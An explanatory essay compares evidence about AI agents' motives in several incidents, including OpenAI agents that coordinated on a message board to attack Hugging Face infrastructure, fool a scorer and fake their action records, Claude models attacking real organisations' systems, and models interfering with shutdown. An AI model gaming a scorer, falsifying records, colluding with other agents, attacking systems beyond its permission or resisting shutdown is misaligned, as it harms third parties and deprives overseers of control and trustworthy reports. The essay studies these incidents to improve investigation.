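In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in its August technical report, saying that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. It called this *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward without doing the task as its designers intended.

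METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked, and less in stealing answers. For the investigation, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days.

In the test, each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code, called a flag. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the specified weakness gave no way to reach the flag. Agents with these tasks began leaving one another messages on an improvised board, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent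 that had got the flag in the wrong way.

This is the best evidence for METR's judgement. An agent that already has the flag and is confident that no legitimate solution exists has little use for an answer key, but knowing how the scorer evaluates submissions could help it a great deal.

METR also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. By 10 July, most of the messages concerned ways of fooling the scorer, and the attack grew out of this work over the next day. For 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, METR had an AI system list every reason they expressed:

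| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what turned up | 44 |
| Another agent's request, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of these 100 agents gave both of the leading reasons, since 97 gave one and 89 gave the other. When the system had to pick each agent's main reason, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. If a quarter of the first group belonged in the second, the two would be equal at about 45%. METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. It thinks many agents in the second group may have wanted the records for something other than a solution, so some of that group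 may belong in the first.

METR acknowledges that it had to trust GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that the model lied.

OpenAI and METR agree on more than their summaries suggest. Both think the agents wanted to pass the test, and OpenAI also describes attempts to trick the scorer. They differ on how going to Hugging Face was meant to help the agents pass. Probably both explanations are right, and some agents had no clear plan. One agent that became a main coordinator hoped to find records of earlier attempts at its own task, and reasoned that even failed attempts might contain something new. The difference still matters for prevention, because giving the agents the scorer's code would have removed most of the reason METR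 gives for going there, but not the reason OpenAI gives.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary from the same day as the two reports, describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. This description compares what the agents did with what OpenAI wanted, and it would be true whichever explanation is correct.

### What the record can answer

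The record has fairly good evidence of how the agents responded to disturbance. When one approach failed, they tried others, and OpenAI found that they were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work. It also found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

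This counts against the idea that the agents simply liked breaking into things, since agents with easy tasks would then have joined in too, although some of them may have finished before they found the board. It doesn't show whether the agents were after the answers or the scorer, because a stuck agent could want either.

The goal of fooling the scorer also explains why agents put a lot of work into altering the records of their own actions, which would be pointless if they only wanted to find answers. But a description without any such goal also fits the agents' behaviour well. Over 90% of the 533 agents that were already using the board quickly joined the attack, and one reasoned that they should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. OpenAI found that probing systems outside the task had sometimes earned a reward during training, and that such probing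 became more common in one of the training runs behind the main model. Perhaps when a task was blocked, the agents probed whatever was in reach out of habit, much as an overtrained rat presses a lever.

In this case, only a rerun could show whether the agents acted out of habit or desire, and METR couldn't do one. After the incident, OpenAI cut off access to the model that ran about 95% of the attacking agents, so neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could query it. That also prevents anyone from probing its activations for a goal. The investigation's agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

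There is better evidence that the agents acted on beliefs, because one of their beliefs was false. They believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, but OpenAI hadn't set one up to do that, so an agent that submitted its calculated flag would have passed. Agents still warned newcomers not to look at their flags, and those that had already seen theirs spent days trying to hide it. Their belief about the scorer can explain this behaviour, while the way it actually worked can't. Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion requires that the agents would have stopped on learning the truth, but nobody told them, so we can't tell from the record whether they would have.

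It is less clear whose goal it was. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts to give the others information, and described this as altruistic. But many of them believed they had already spoilt their chances by seeing the flag, so they had little to lose. An agent that had devised one kind of experiment cancelled its own version minutes before it submitted, because the risk to its task seemed greater than the benefit. We would expect this if the agent put its own task first.

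OpenAI has since run the test with the standing instructions and surrounding software that its products use, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The behaviour evidently depends heavily on the circumstances. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. It also doesn't help decide between the rival goals, since an agent looking for answers and an agent looking for the scorer might both obey an instruction to stay within bounds.

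### What did Claude think it was attacking?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a different kind of false belief. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had got into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total.

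| Model | What it took its target to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Part of the exercise, and later a real company | Continued every time |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Possibly real, and then part of a simulation | Continued |
| An internal research model | Part of the exercise, and later a real company | Stopped |

We can infer very little about what a model wants from an attack alone. Suppose a model values capturing the flag at 10, counts harm to a real company as a loss of *h*, and believes with probability *p* that the company is real. It will attack if *p* × *h* is less than 10. If *h* is 100, the model attacks only if it thinks the chance that the company is real is below 10%. If *h* is 5, it attacks even when it is certain. An observer who sees the attack learns only that *p* × *h* is below 10. The model may have innocently underestimated the chance that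 the company was real, or it may have cared little about the harm.

The research model comes closest to separating the two, because its belief changed during the run while its task stayed the same. It concluded that the target had nothing to do with the exercise and stopped, which suggests that it gave some weight to avoiding harm to real systems. Opus 4.7 also came to see that its target was real, but carried on. Anthropic explains that the model took the real company to be part of the challenge, but in its detailed account it reports this reasoning in only two of the four runs. In those two runs, the model believed both that the company was real and that attacking it was allowed, so the observer also has to account for its belief about permission.

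Mythos 5 is the hardest case. Early on, it reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. If that was an honest mistake, it was trying to solve an exercise. If it reached that conclusion because it could then continue, its goal of getting the flag produced the false belief. One could test this by giving the model the same clues in a task where it would have to stop if it were in a simulation. If it accepted the clues only when they let it continue, its conclusion depended on something other than the clues.

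Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, because the models did what the evaluation asked. This seems right in that the models tried only to capture the flag. But capturing the flag and capturing it regardless of the harm to other people are different goals, and Anthropic meant to assign only the first. Anthropic also warns against drawing conclusions from the differences between the three models, since the incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

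### Models that resisted being shut down

Unclear instructions had already caused a dispute about goals in 2025. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. A natural interpretation was that o3 was trying to preserve itself.

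Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the cause was ambiguous instructions rather than self-preservation. The models had been told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would make finishing impossible. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model treated the problems as its main job. When they reworded the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown came first, even if some problems remained unsolved, interference fell to zero in Gemini, o3 and o4-mini.

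A model with a strong goal of staying on should have kept interfering, so this was a good test, though it can't exclude a weak preference for staying on that a clear instruction outweighs. Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), reported that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered despite explicit instructions not to, in some cases up to 97% of the time. The rate varied with how clear the instruction was and how strongly the prompt suggested self-preservation. Ambiguous instructions seem to explain the runs that Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied, but perhaps not all the others. Another way to separate the two goals would be to schedule the shutdown for after the last problem. A model whose only goal was to finish the problems would then have no reason to interfere, but a model with a goal of staying on still would.

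### Lessons from apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird". Some people thought she had invented a name for the swan, but she may just have been signing about the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee named Nim, reviewed the video recordings and found that many of Nim's signs followed prompts from his teachers.

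Summerfield and colleagues think ape researchers attributed human traits too freely, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They see the same faults in research on AI scheming and want researchers to state their hypotheses and include control conditions.

One can reply that a single well-documented case is enough to show that a system *can* do something, and that rare behaviour matters if it does serious harm. Real incidents also weaken the complaint that researchers coax models into misbehaving in artificial scenarios, since OpenAI never asked its agents to attack Hugging Face. But to show why a system acted as it did, researchers still need the comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues ask for, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda's reworded instructions show that such comparisons can be easy to run.

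METR's report is open to some of the same criticism. It contains many striking quotations, but OpenAI allowed only thirty to appear in their original wording. METR also reported counts, but an AI system did most of the counting, and there was no control group. Agents that came across the board while they had a solvable task would have been a useful one.

### Can we believe what a model writes?

METR's figures for motives depend on what the agents wrote to themselves before acting. One reason to trust this reasoning is that the agents wrote openly in it about cheating. Agents faked records of actions in at least 96 transcripts, mostly as small tests, but METR saw no similar interest in faking the reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but it notes that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, which may have left them unconcerned about who would read it and given them less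 reason to lie.

An honest account can still be wrong or incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Those models are old now, but the study shows that a fluent explanation can leave out what changed the answer.

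The agents' statements also weren't independent. Nearly all of the attackers were copies of one model, and they were reading the same board. In one exchange, an agent urged another to sacrifice its attempt because the result would save hundreds, and the second agent then reasoned that the experiment had high value to many. So when 97 out of 100 agents mention the scorer, this is much weaker evidence than 97 independent witnesses would be.

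An agent's reasoning is better evidence of its goal when it predicts what the agent does next. One of the leading agents on the board wrote that Hugging Face might turn out to be connected to the practice programs, though it thought this unlikely. It assigned others to look for a connection, they found none, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack. This fits its stated motive well, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time rather than lost interest.

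An experimenter with access to the model could take a transcript up to the moment an agent joins the attack, replace the agent's remarks about the scorer with remarks about something else, and let the model continue many times. If it joined just as often as with the original remarks, those remarks probably weren't why it joined.

### What an incident report should state

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents like these systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. The investigators should list the rival goals before they read the transcripts, since anyone who reads first will be drawn to whichever goal fits the most memorable passages. For each goal, they should report the evidence and describe a test that would separate it from the others. For the Hugging Face attack, the list might look like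 this:

| What the agents may have been doing | Evidence for it | A test, and what it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how the scorer worked | They already had the flags, and about 60% seemed to have this as their main motive | Give them the scorer's code at the start, and they leave Hugging Face alone |
| Looking for solutions | About 30% seemed to have this or finding records as their main motive | Give them the scorer's code, and they go on searching |
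| Helping the other agents | Some risked their own attempts | Offer the same choice to agents that are likely to pass, and they still take the risk |
| Probing out of habit when a task was blocked | Training had sometimes rewarded it | Tell them that nobody will count their scores, and they carry on as before |

The report should also state what the agents believed about their target and about what they were allowed to do, because the same action can point to different goals depending on those beliefs. If an AI system classified the motives, the report should say how many of its classifications a person checked. The tests in the last column have to be run on the model that was involved. A developer has good reasons to restrict access to that model after an incident, but it should keep a copy that investigators can run under security controls.
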